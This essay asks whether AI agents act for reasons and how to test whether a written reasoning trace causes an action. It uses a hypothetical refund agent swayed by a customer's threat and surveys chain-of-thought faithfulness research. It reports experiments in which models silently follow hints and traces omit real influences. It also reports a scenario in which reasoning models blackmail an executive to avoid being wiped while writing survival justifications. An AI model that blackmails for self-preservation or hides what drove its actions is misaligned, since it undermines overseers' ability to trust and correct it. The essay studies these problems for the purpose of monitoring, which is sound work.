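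The manager can leave the dispute over the lawyer's knowledge unresolved. The lawyer's proof is sound whether or not his belief rests on it, and a court could rely on the proof. But what he believes about his next client will depend on the cards, so anyone who wants to predict that belief has to know about them.

### The case for saying that agents have reasons

All of this assumes that the AI agent acted on a reason. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, grants that robots have explanatory reasons. Sandis calls their programming a structuring cause of their behaviour, and their surroundings supply the triggering causes. Whether robots also have motivating reasons is a further question.

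Training disposed the refund agent to approve certain requests (a structuring cause), and a customer's message led it to pay (a triggering cause). This explains the payment without mentioning motivating reasons, but it doesn't show that the agent has none. People's actions also have structuring causes, such as an upbringing, and triggering causes, such as an insult, yet people still act for reasons. The explanation does show that an intelligible action isn't enough to prove that an agent has motivating reasons.

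Daniel Dennett set a low bar for having beliefs and desires. To take what he called the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that if this works reliably, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether it has them. The refund agent would probably qualify, because the shop's staff can predict most of what it does from the policy and the order records. But the stance gives no special authority to what the agent writes about itself, because its rationale is just more behaviour. If an observer can predict the agent better by assuming that it wants to avoid bad reviews than by accepting the reason in its rationale, the observer should assume that it wants to avoid bad reviews.

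Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a more exact definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so the car's destruction is a side effect.

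The formal definition uses a causal model with three kinds of variable: chance events, the agent's decision, and its utility, which is a number for how good the result is for the agent. Write π for the policy the agent follows, π′ for one it could have followed instead, and *Y* for a set of outcomes. The agent intends *Y* if, for some π′,

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with *Y* fixed at what π would have produced

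and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The last condition keeps side effects out. Using a set allows for people like Alice, who gives to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and who would not do it for any one of these alone. The full definition also fixes the outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent's choice matters, so that it does not intend results it believes it cannot affect.

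Suppose a refund agent gains 10 units of utility if no bad review appears and loses 4 if it pays the refund. Paying is worth 6, and refusing is worth 0 because the customer will then write a bad review. If we guarantee that there will be no review, refusing is worth 10, so the agent would refuse. This shows that it intended to prevent the review by paying. Now suppose the agent gains the 10 for settling a valid claim instead. Refusing is still worth 0 when the review is ruled out, so the agent would still pay, and it did not intend to prevent the review.

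Nobody can read a model's utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition of intention, in which an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes what the agent does. They prove that this definition agrees with their utility-based one for an agent that maximises its utility under every such guarantee and switches policy only when that strictly increases its utility. When a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get help to the user.

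But the same method can give a strange result. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive. When the user repeated the request and added that they already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. The extra English sentence probably alerted it to what the text was about, but a naive reading of the change implies that GPT-4 had originally intended to teach the user to make explosives. The words a tester uses to state a guarantee may themselves change an agent's behaviour, much as "defect" did in the trigger-word case.

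The definition has two further limits for anyone reading logs. First, it treats reasons as outcomes the agent is trying to bring about, but "defect reported, within 30 days" is a pair of facts about the past. To test the entry, the shop would have to turn it into an aim, such as compensating customers with valid claims, and then see whether the agent still pays when the customer's bank has already returned the money. Second, the definition starts from a decision. It copes well with a nervous driver who runs over a pedestrian without realising that this is the uncle he was on his way to kill, because the driver does not believe he is killing his uncle. But the climber made no decision, and the model cannot represent how his desire loosened his grip.

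### Giving and asking for reasons

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom would instead look for reasons in the practice of giving and asking for them. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) traces the idea that language depends on this practice to Sellars and to Brandom's development of his work. For Brandom, asserting something means undertaking a commitment. Others may ask what entitles the speaker to it, hold the speaker to what follows from it, and withdraw their trust if the speaker has no good answer. Brandom calls the way speakers track one another's commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping".

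In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that language models stand outside this practice. They produce candidate moves, and people decide whether those moves count as reasons. If the manager questions the refund and the agent replies that there was a defect, the manager judges the reply, and the shop bears the loss if it was wrong. Better models would not change this, in his view, because having a commitment means occupying a position among others who can challenge and sanction you, and no test of a model's abilities could show that it occupies one. He also argues that evidence that some models can report on their own internal states does not change this, since an accurate report about causes is still not a commitment that the model has to defend. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

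Brandom's theory is partly favourable to language models, because it makes meaning depend on inference, which they are good at. But he distinguishes several versions of the view. He prefers "strong inferentialism", in which the relevant moves include responding to what one perceives and acting on what one concludes. "Hyper-inferentialism" requires only inferences from sentences to other sentences. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that a model trained only on text may fit the hyper version but not the strong one, while models that also handle images could fit the strong one. An agent that can look up an order and pay out money is further from the text-only case, but it still lacks the standing that Fenoglio thinks decisive.

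The main question is whether having a reason depends on how a system works or on how others may treat it. Fenoglio's argument is persuasive about accountability, since a refund agent has nothing to lose when its answer is bad, but it is weaker about explanation. A man alone on an island still lights a fire because he is cold, even though nobody can challenge him. A defender of Brandom could reply that the man learned to act for reasons among other people. But then he brought an ability with him to the island, and tests could provide evidence about whether a model has a comparable ability.

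Some sceptics instead deny that AI agents can act for reasons because they lack consciousness. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity could act for moral reasons without being conscious, because it could still act, possess moral concepts, and respond to and understand moral reasons. This argument removes that ground for scepticism, but it does not show that any existing agent has these capacities.

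### Chalmers's thought log

A log could in principle record what an agent believes and wants without relying on what the agent writes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes "thought logging", in which a separate system would examine an AI system's computations and list its propositional attitudes over time. These are stances towards a claim, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability. His example log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

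An extension that Chalmers calls "reason logging" would link two attitudes whenever the earlier one played a substantial part in forming the later one. This is close to a causal account of basing. In the refund case, if the agent's representation of the threat played a substantial part in its decision to pay, the log would link the two, even if the agent had written only about the defect.

Reasoning traces come in sentences and sometimes include goals, so in the best case they would serve as thought logs. Chalmers warns that they are often inaccurate about a model's internal processes and probably leave out important attitudes. He looks to methods that examine the network directly. For example, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then used a probe to read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a white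 piece on a square instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that it was using a representation of the board. But such a probe finds only the propositions that researchers train it to find, and it detects something like belief. The method does not obviously extend to goals, and the manager would need to know an agent's goals to tell whether it is applying the policy or avoiding bad reviews.

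Anyone who doubts that AI systems have minds can still accept much of this. Chalmers suggests speaking of "generalized" propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70.

The proposal, which Tsvetkov takes up in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, faces a problem familiar from Davidson's work on interpreting other people. Several combinations of beliefs and goals may fit the same system equally well. If nothing about the system favours one of them, a thought log will partly reflect the logging designer's choices. Chalmers acknowledges that theories which identify a state's content by how the system uses it often leave several interpretations open, and he favours combining them with evidence of what in the world the state responds to. This should narrow the options for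 simple facts, such as whether the message contains a threat. It is less clear that it would settle whether the agent's goal was to obey the policy or to be seen to obey it, if both goals always produce the same behaviour.

### If agents have no reasons of their own

Even if the sceptics are right and AI agents have no motivating reasons at all, an auditor could still check the refund against the policy, the manager could still test whether the threat made a difference, and a monitor could still use the trace to predict trouble. Even the question about deviant chains would remain in a usable form, because someone could rewrite the trace to test whether it affects the action through what it says or through its length, without crediting the model with a mind.

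If the agent could not act on a reason, we could no longer say that it took the defect to settle whether to pay. "Its reason was the defect" could only be shorthand for a causal claim, and anyone making that claim would have to be ready to test it. Neither Hieronymi's account nor Anscombe's idea that agents know their own reasons without observation would apply to the agent. Anyone applying a rule that depends on motive would have to find the motive in a person or settle for a causal test.

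Whether an agent can act on reasons also affects how its rationale can be criticized. Suppose the agent wrote that it approved the refund because of the defect, but reruns show that it would have paid anyone who made the threat, even without a defect. The entry is wrong whether or not agents have reasons, but only someone who thinks they do could call it a pretext.

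## Testing whether a written rationale affects the action

To find out whether the refund agent paid because of what it wrote in its reasoning trace, someone has to change the trace and run the agent again. Comparing past logs isn't enough. Suppose the agent approved 97% of claims when its trace mentioned a defect and 12% of the others. The traces may have led to the approvals, but the customers' messages may equally have led to both the traces and the approvals.

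### Interventions

The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed accounts of causation that deal with this problem. On their "interventionist" view, one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the right way with a barometer. Barometer readings predict storms because air pressure affects both, and moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. But if an experimenter looked up the air pressure each day and set the needle to match, the readings would still predict storms. So the experimenter must not base the change on another cause of the outcome. The intervention must also be "surgical", which means that it can affect the outcome only through the thing it changes. Giving patients a useless drug fails this test, for example,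 because being treated can help them recover through a placebo effect.

This account does not define causation in simpler terms, since changing something is a way of causing something. The encyclopedia entry accepts that but argues that the account is still informative. For someone reading a log, the account specifies which experiment would support a causal claim.

Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to the value x from outside. In a context *c*, the effect of rationale *r* rather than *r′* on the action is then

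P(action | do(rationale = r), c) − P(action | do(rationale = r′), c)

This is easier to measure for a language model than for a person. Pearl (2013) notes in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that researchers can rarely test the same individual both with and without a treatment, but the shop can restart its agent from the same context as often as it likes. A trace that an investigator pastes in also has the same effect as an identical trace the model wrote, because the model's input is the same. Choosing *r′* is the difficult part.

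### Rerunning the refund

Suppose the shop reruns the complaint 100 times in each of four versions, with these invented results.

| Customer's message | Reasoning trace | Approvals out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect and threat | As the agent first wrote it | 94 |
| Defect and threat | Same, but says there is no defect | 90 |
| Threat only | Same, but says there is no defect | 38 |
| Defect only | The agent writes a new one | 31 |

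Reversing the sentence about the defect reduces approvals by 4, a difference that could easily arise by chance between two batches of 100. Also removing the defect from the customer's message reduces approvals by another 52. So the defect makes a large difference to whether the agent pays, while the sentence about it has little or no effect. A consideration can therefore be a cause of an action even when the sentence stating it has no effect.

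Pearl's paper supplies a way to separate the two routes. One of his examples is job discrimination. An applicant's sex might affect their qualifications, and so affect hiring indirectly, but a court wants to know whether the employer would have decided differently if the applicant's sex had been different and everything else the same. That is the direct effect. In the refund case, the defect could affect the payment through the trace or directly. Write A(message, trace) for the number of approvals, and treat the reversed trace as the one the agent would have written if there had been no defect. Then

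total effect = A(defect, original trace) − A(no defect, reversed trace) = 94 − 38 = 56

natural direct effect = A(defect, reversed trace) − A(no defect, reversed trace) = 90 − 38 = 52

The remaining 4 depend on the trace. It would be easy to conclude that the trace has almost no power over the agent, but that would be premature. What Pearl calls the natural indirect effect requires a fifth batch, with the defect removed from the message and the original trace left in place:

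natural indirect effect = A(no defect, original trace) − A(no defect, reversed trace)

If the fifth batch produced 40 approvals, this effect would be 2, and the sentence would have almost no influence on the decision. If it produced 88, the effect would be 50. The agent would then usually pay if it found a defect in either the message or the trace, and in the second batch the message would have been enough without the trace. The four original batches are consistent with both results.

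The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect, because the effect through one route can depend on the state of the other. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and benefits from the treatment only when taking aspirin. The treatment therefore does nothing if we keep the patient off aspirin, but works if we give the patient aspirin whether or not they are treated.

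Removing the threat reduces approvals by 63, so the threat is also a cause, although it never appears in the trace. The separate effects of the defect and the threat add up to 119, more than the total of 94 approvals, so they can't be read as shares of that total. This would make sense if the agent seldom pays unless both are present.

The last batch doesn't show whether the threat worked through the trace, because the agent wrote a new trace. To find out, the shop could paste the original trace into a version of the complaint without the threat. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Thought Branches*, using a reasoning model and 40 multiple-choice questions. They took reasoning that the model had written after seeing a hint, but that didn't mention the hint, and moved it sentence by sentence into a prompt without the hint. The more of it they moved, the more often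 the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had therefore acted at least partly through the written reasoning.

### Experiments that edit the reasoning

Many later experiments build on those in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used a model with 175 billion parameters. To test whether the model's reasoning affected its answer, the researchers cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. In a second test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. One question says that 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, and asks what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the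 options, and chose 4.67%.

The results varied widely across eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On algebra problems like this one, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of science questions. Reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on the algebra problems but left it at 96% on the easiest science questions. But the gain in accuracy is a poor guide to whether the reasoning affects the answer. On a set of logic questions, reasoning improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers were more sensitive to the reasoning than on any other set except algebra.

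Lanham and colleagues also tested whether a trace's exact wording or its length could affect the answer, as length does for the refund agent that approves after any 400 words. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing it made little difference. Neither length nor exact wording seems to explain why reasoning helped this model.

More recently, Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. He reversed the logic of its first reasoning step, had it rewrite the rest, and used another model to judge how similar the new answer was to the old one. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but only 20% of mathematics cases. In one case the agent had to start from the premise that people are not warming the climate, and it still gave practically its original answer.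 These percentages may rest on very few cases, because the paper describes a set of 500 queries but later refers to an audit of 30 traces. The agent was also answering questions, which is quite a different task from paying out money.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a declared reason by having models fill in a structured record before making a decision. To mark a chemistry answer, for instance, a model ticked off the items in a rubric and then gave a score. Because the rubric determines the score, anyone who edits a tick knows exactly how the score should change. They measured how often a model's decision matched its own record, and how often it matched both that record and an edited one. Across 12 models, the second figure was on average 18 to 23 percentage points lower on three of the four benchmarks. When predicting what a short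 program would output, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own record 74% of the time but matched both records only 16% of the time, probably because it could work out the output from the program itself.

So if the shop's agent had to fill in "defect reported" and "within 30 days" before deciding, a supervisor might change one of those entries and see the refund go through anyway. But a model can try to follow an edited record and fail, as when a small model gets the sum wrong on an edited rubric. When Somov and colleagues had a separate tool compute the decision from the record, most of the gaps fell below 3 points. Telling the models more firmly to follow the record had small and inconsistent effects. Training them to do so worked better, though not on every benchmark.

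The tool removes the arithmetic problem, but it changes the system under test, because the record now determines the decision by design. The shop could do the same by having ordinary software pay the refund whenever both entries are "yes". The entries would then certainly cause the refund, but the threat could still affect what the agent entered.

A written trace seems to affect the answer much more when the task is hard. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a correct trace, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small Google model, followed the altered step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general exam questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of edit differed between these sets, but when the edits only altered numbers, the rate still rose from 3.9% on school mathematics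 to 64.5% on hard multi-step arithmetic. Applying a two-line refund policy is an easy task, so a capable agent may not need its trace to do it.

### Experiments that change the model's internal activity

Researchers can also intervene inside the network while leaving the text unchanged. In "activation patching", they record the numbers that the network computes at some point in one run and copy them into the same point in another run.

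Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used both methods on the same problems. They gave small Qwen models lists of facts about invented words, in the form "The r of X is Y", and asked questions that took two to six look-ups to answer. The models had to write down the result of each look-up. For each step, the researchers prepared a version in which the look-up gave a different word, so they knew what the final answer should become if the model relied on that step.

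With Qwen3-4B, copying in the activity from the altered version (patching) switched the answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases. Copying the same activity to a random position did so in about 11%. Altering the activity for the original fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer 83% of the time, so 76.9% is close to the most that patching could achieve. Editing the written word worked in 88.2% of cases, and its advantage over patching was greatest on the shortest problems.

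Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how far answers depend on the reasoning. Whether they do depends on the question being asked. An edited word is available to every layer of the network and stays in the text for the model to read again, while a patch changes activity in one layer at a few positions. Editing the text is the better test of whether the agent would have acted differently if it had written something else. Patching gives better evidence about whether the model's processing of a written step carries the information to the answer.

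The smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed its reasoning less as the problems got longer. Patching switched its answer in 68% of cases on problems with two look-ups, but only 30% on those with six. Jia and Mu, by contrast, found that Gemma followed its reasoning more on harder tasks.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, did not aim for a particular new answer. They replaced the network's activity at the positions of the reasoning text with activity from a run that had no reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of other positions. Their index for each layer is

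(drop from reasoning positions − drop from control positions) / (sum of the two drops)

with zero for negative values and for drops too small to measure reliably. If the two drops were 0.6 and 0.2, the index would be 0.5.

Qwen3-4B, whose answers Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane could switch three times out of four, had an average index of 0.0000 on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The tasks probably explain some of the difference, because a model has to follow the chain to answer a chain of questions about invented words, but it may know straight away whether a general-knowledge claim is true. The measures also differ. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a model may read its reasoning in early layers and move the information to other positions, where patching the reasoning text in a later layer would miss it. A zero therefore doesn't prove that the model bypassed its reasoning.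 The shop also can't rely on a published score for its model, because the same model can give such different results on different tasks.

### When the action stays the same

Jia and Mu write that if a model recovers the correct answer after an edit, the written reasoning did not causally determine the output. Khanzadeh goes further and calls such reasoning "Reasoning Theater", a justification for a decision made elsewhere. Neither conclusion follows, because an action can have more than one sufficient cause, and the written reasoning could still have been one of them even if the model recovers the answer after the edit.

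Andreas and Guenther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, describe a neuron *e* that fires if either of two others, *c* and *a*, fires (e = c ∨ a). When both fire, silencing only one makes no difference to *e*, but silencing both stops it from firing. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If a neuron counted as a cause only when silencing it alone made a difference, neither *c* nor *a* would be a cause of *e* firing. On Andreas and Guenther's own account, roughly, an event is a cause if the effect follows from it in a model that otherwise leaves open whether the effect occurs. Both neurons meet this condition.

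A related problem is preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that another would have produced if the first had failed. The refund agent might decide by reading its trace, but fall back on the customer's message when the trace makes no sense. The trace would then have caused the payment, yet garbling it would not stop the payment. Cases like this have been hard for theories that define causes by what would have happened without them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led David Lewis to revise his counterfactual theory fairly radically.

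There is good evidence that models can reach an answer in more than one way. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models on four tasks that each had two possible answers. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted misleading reasoning on a task about spotting anachronisms, every model changed more than half of its answers, even though the models could, on the whole, do this task about as well without reasoning. Replacing a trace with a misleading one can therefore show that the trace overrides the answer a model would otherwise have given, even when deleting the trace shows that the model doesn't need it.

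Cox and colleagues also found that on most tasks they could predict a model's final answer from its network activity before it wrote any reasoning. The exception was logical deduction, where reasoning helped most of the models a good deal. They could often reverse a model's conclusion by pushing its activity towards the opposite answer while it was writing. Sometimes the model invented a premise to fit the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. An early inclination can therefore shape the reasoning, but the reasoning can still have an effect afterwards, as the anachronism results show.

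A model can also use its reasoning to recover from an altered step. Across all of Jia and Mu's tests, Gemma followed the altered step in 27.8% of cases, ignored it in 45.3%, and corrected it in the other 26.9%, with a remark such as "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". An edit that prompts a correction has affected what the model writes, and the corrected text may then determine the answer. Khanzadeh notices the same behaviour in his agent but counts it as evidence against the trace, even though the correction appeared in the trace.

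It is unclear how common such corrections are. Jia and Mu used another model to sort the recoveries, and the share it labelled as ignoring the edit ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded its instructions. Two human annotators reclassified many of the supposed corrections as ignoring the edit. The share of wrong answers is a much more reliable figure.

Disrupting a model's reasoning can change how it reaches an answer even when the answer stays the same. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted the reasoning of nine models on problems that all of them could solve. Their insertions included random characters, encyclopedia text and false mathematical facts. The models nearly always recovered, but some edits more than tripled the length of their reasoning. When a model is only answering a question, the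 main effects are delay and expense. An agent might look up other orders or write to the customer along the way, so the shop could record the same refund even though the agent had acted quite differently.

To show that the sentence about the defect has no effect, the shop has to test it when the agent has no other source of information about the defect. In the fifth batch, therefore, the defect appears only in the trace. If approvals stay near 38, the sentence has no effect even on its own. If they rise to 88, the sentence was at least capable of producing the refund. This test would not distinguish overdetermination from preemption, because in both cases the agent approves the refund when one source is removed and the other remains. Someone would have to trace the computation inside the model to tell them apart.

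### Edits the model would not have written

An inserted sentence may affect the model by being out of place as well as by what it states. This is the placebo problem again, since the experimenter wants to test only the effect of the content. An odd sentence may also have too little effect if the model disregards it as a mistake.

Macar and colleagues tested this in a scenario where an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the assistant at 5pm. They collected traces in which four reasoning models decided to blackmail him, and inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or an alternative plan. Sentences written by hand, by other models, or even by the same model in other runs changed the rate of blackmail very little. The researchers then had the model write the next sentence many times from the same point, and kept the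 versions that expressed the idea they wanted. These had much larger effects, and in some cases the blackmail stopped entirely. A weak response to a handwritten edit may therefore be due more to the edit than to the model's reasoning.

Resampling of this kind keeps the new text natural, but it takes many runs. Macar and colleagues used 100 reruns for each sentence in their main analysis. A sentence chosen because it expresses doubt may also differ in other ways, such as by proposing another course of action, so the experimenter measures the effect of the whole sentence and not of the doubt alone. The method also works only for things the model sometimes writes. If a customer has clearly reported a defect, the refund agent may never write that there is no defect, and the shop would have to go back to editing by hand.

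A model might also realise that someone has tampered with its reasoning and deliberately behave differently. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in four open models. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance at detecting changes. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better, even when the second half of their reasoning had been removed. They did well mainly when told that a trace contained an irrelevant extra step and asked to locate it, which they did correctly between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. Deliberate reactions to tampering therefore seem unlikely to explain the results for models like these, although a model may still respond to odd text without being able to report it. The study could not include the leading commercial models because their providers do not let outsiders insert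 reasoning. For the same reason, a shop that uses one of those models could not run most of these experiments.

Deleting a sentence may not remove its point, because the model may make the same point later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the point stayed out of the rest of the trace. In the blackmail scenario, statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them made almost no difference to what the models did, whereas removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

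Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were rationalizations, but they don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation influenced the models. The refund reruns illustrate why they are right to be cautious. The emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, so the prospect of being wiped could have helped cause the blackmail even if the sentences about survival had no effect. To test that, someone would have to remove any mention of the wipe from the emails and see whether the models still blackmailed the executive.

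## Influences that a rationale leaves out

A rationale can leave out something that affected what the agent did, as the refund agent's trace does by omitting the threat. This fault is independent of stating a reason that had no effect, as the blackmailing models may have done when they wrote about their own survival. Even if every reason an agent states made a difference, it could still have omitted the one with the largest effect.

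Editing a trace can show that a stated reason had no effect on what the agent did, but it can't reveal an influence the trace leaves out, because there is no sentence to edit. To find an omitted influence, the tester has to change the agent's input and then read what the agent writes.

### The hint experiment

The standard test uses multiple-choice questions and has four steps.

1. Ask a model a question and record its answer.
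2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cue's answer.
4. Check whether the trace in those cases acknowledges the cue.

The score is the share of switches in which the trace acknowledges the cue. Because the rest of the prompt stays the same, a switch is evidence that the cue caused it. But a model that answers at random on hard questions will sometimes pick C anyway, so the tester should also know how often that happens without a cue.

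If the agent's decisions vary, the shop could repeat the test many times. Suppose the agent approves the complaint in 90 of 100 runs with the threat and 31 of 100 runs without it, writing a new trace each time. At least 59 of the 90 approvals then depended on the threat, though nobody can say which. If only 20 of the 90 traces mention the threat, at least 39 of the approvals that depended on it have traces that omit it.

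Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in a set of example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as option B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and that biases of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern, and when it pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

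In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. They used six kinds of cue, including a suggestion from someone else, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in about 25% of the cases where it followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, notes that the traces that omitted the cue were longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

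### Results on more recent models

Young gave the same six kinds of cue to 12 open-weight models and collected 10,276 switched answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was only 53.9% for suggestions from other people, the kind of cue closest to a customer's threat.

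A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a shop that receives only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgements in the trace.

An agent learns much of what it knows from tools, and Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this matters. Their cues were facts about the user's preferences. In one scenario, a model advises on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees and can learn the user's politics from a short profile or from raw material such as emails. The same text appeared either in the user's message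 or in the result of a tool call. They also asked for more than a mention, counting a trace as open only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. The share of all answers that followed the preference silently is then

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those traces record the decision, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

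All 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, and also when they had to infer it from raw material. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. The models probably noticed the cues, because each of the 11 that took a separate reading test identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time.

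Some of the answers that don't mention the cue may not have been influenced by it, since an answer can match the user's preference by chance. Chance matches make up a larger share of all matches when a cue has less influence. Gema and colleagues limited this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue, but they could not remove it. The result is still a warning for the shop. If the threat were in an old email that the agent retrieved rather than in the complaint, the trace might be even less likely to mention its influence.

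Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and say how it had shaped the answer, but this did not reliably help. The gap between how often the models mentioned cues in tool results and cues in user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models mentioned cues in user messages less often.

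### What counts as acknowledging a cue

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged cues 39% of the time according to Chen and colleagues, and 59% according to another study cited by Barez and colleagues. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, obtained both 74.8% and 94.8%. The studies used different questions and cues, but Young's two figures come from the same traces.

Young scored all 10,276 switched answers in three ways. A search for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgements in 74.4% of the traces. Three language models then reviewed the traces in which the search found nothing, which raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the cue had served as a *reason* for the answer, counted acknowledgements in 69.7%.

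The choice of method mattered most for suggestions from other people, where the search with reviewers found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of 2,034 cases and Claude found one in 53.9%. In 883 cases, only the search with reviewers found an acknowledgement, while the reverse happened twice. A typical disputed trace mentions that the professor suggested B, then includes a promise of careful analysis and a statement that the model "also" arrives at B. This wording presents the suggestion as irrelevant to the answer.

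Young finds both readings defensible and had no human labels to compare them with. But the model had switched to B after seeing the professor's suggestion, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. In the refund log, "the customer threatens a bad review, but I am approving this because of the defect" would pass a word search for the threat and still mislead the manager about why the agent paid. The manager would at least learn of the threat and could test whether it affected the decision.

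The scoring method also changes how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when scored by the search and reviewers, at 98.9%, but seventh when scored by Claude, at 68.3%. A shop choosing a model for its openness would need to know whether a published score counts any mention or only admissions of influence.

### Does silence make a trace unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues treat an explanation as an account of why and how a model produced its output. They argue that a trace is faithful only if its steps matter to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on those steps, and the trace includes every critical cause. They also list sound reasoning as a criterion, though they allow that a faithful trace may contain a model's bad reasoning.

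The hint experiments are part of the evidence that traces often fall short as accounts of how a model reached its answer. In other cases, a model makes an error in its working and later uses the right figure without comment, so following the written steps would give a different answer. A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity found that it added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate ("something near 36 plus something near 60") with a more exact calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying digits, as taught in school.

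They expect such gaps to persist because a network computes along many pathways at once, while a text can describe only one sequence of steps. They conclude that a trace may be useful for communication and monitoring, but that nobody should treat it as an explanation without further checks. They classified 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning with the help of GPT-4o and found that 217 treated traces as explanations without such checks.

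Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies to an earlier version of this argument. They agree that a text must compress what the network does, but conclude that a missing cue may therefore show only that the trace is incomplete, and that what the trace includes may still be accurate. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which omitted the cue in at least 80% of switched answers. They then looked for signs that the traces that omitted the cue were still part of how the models reached their answers.

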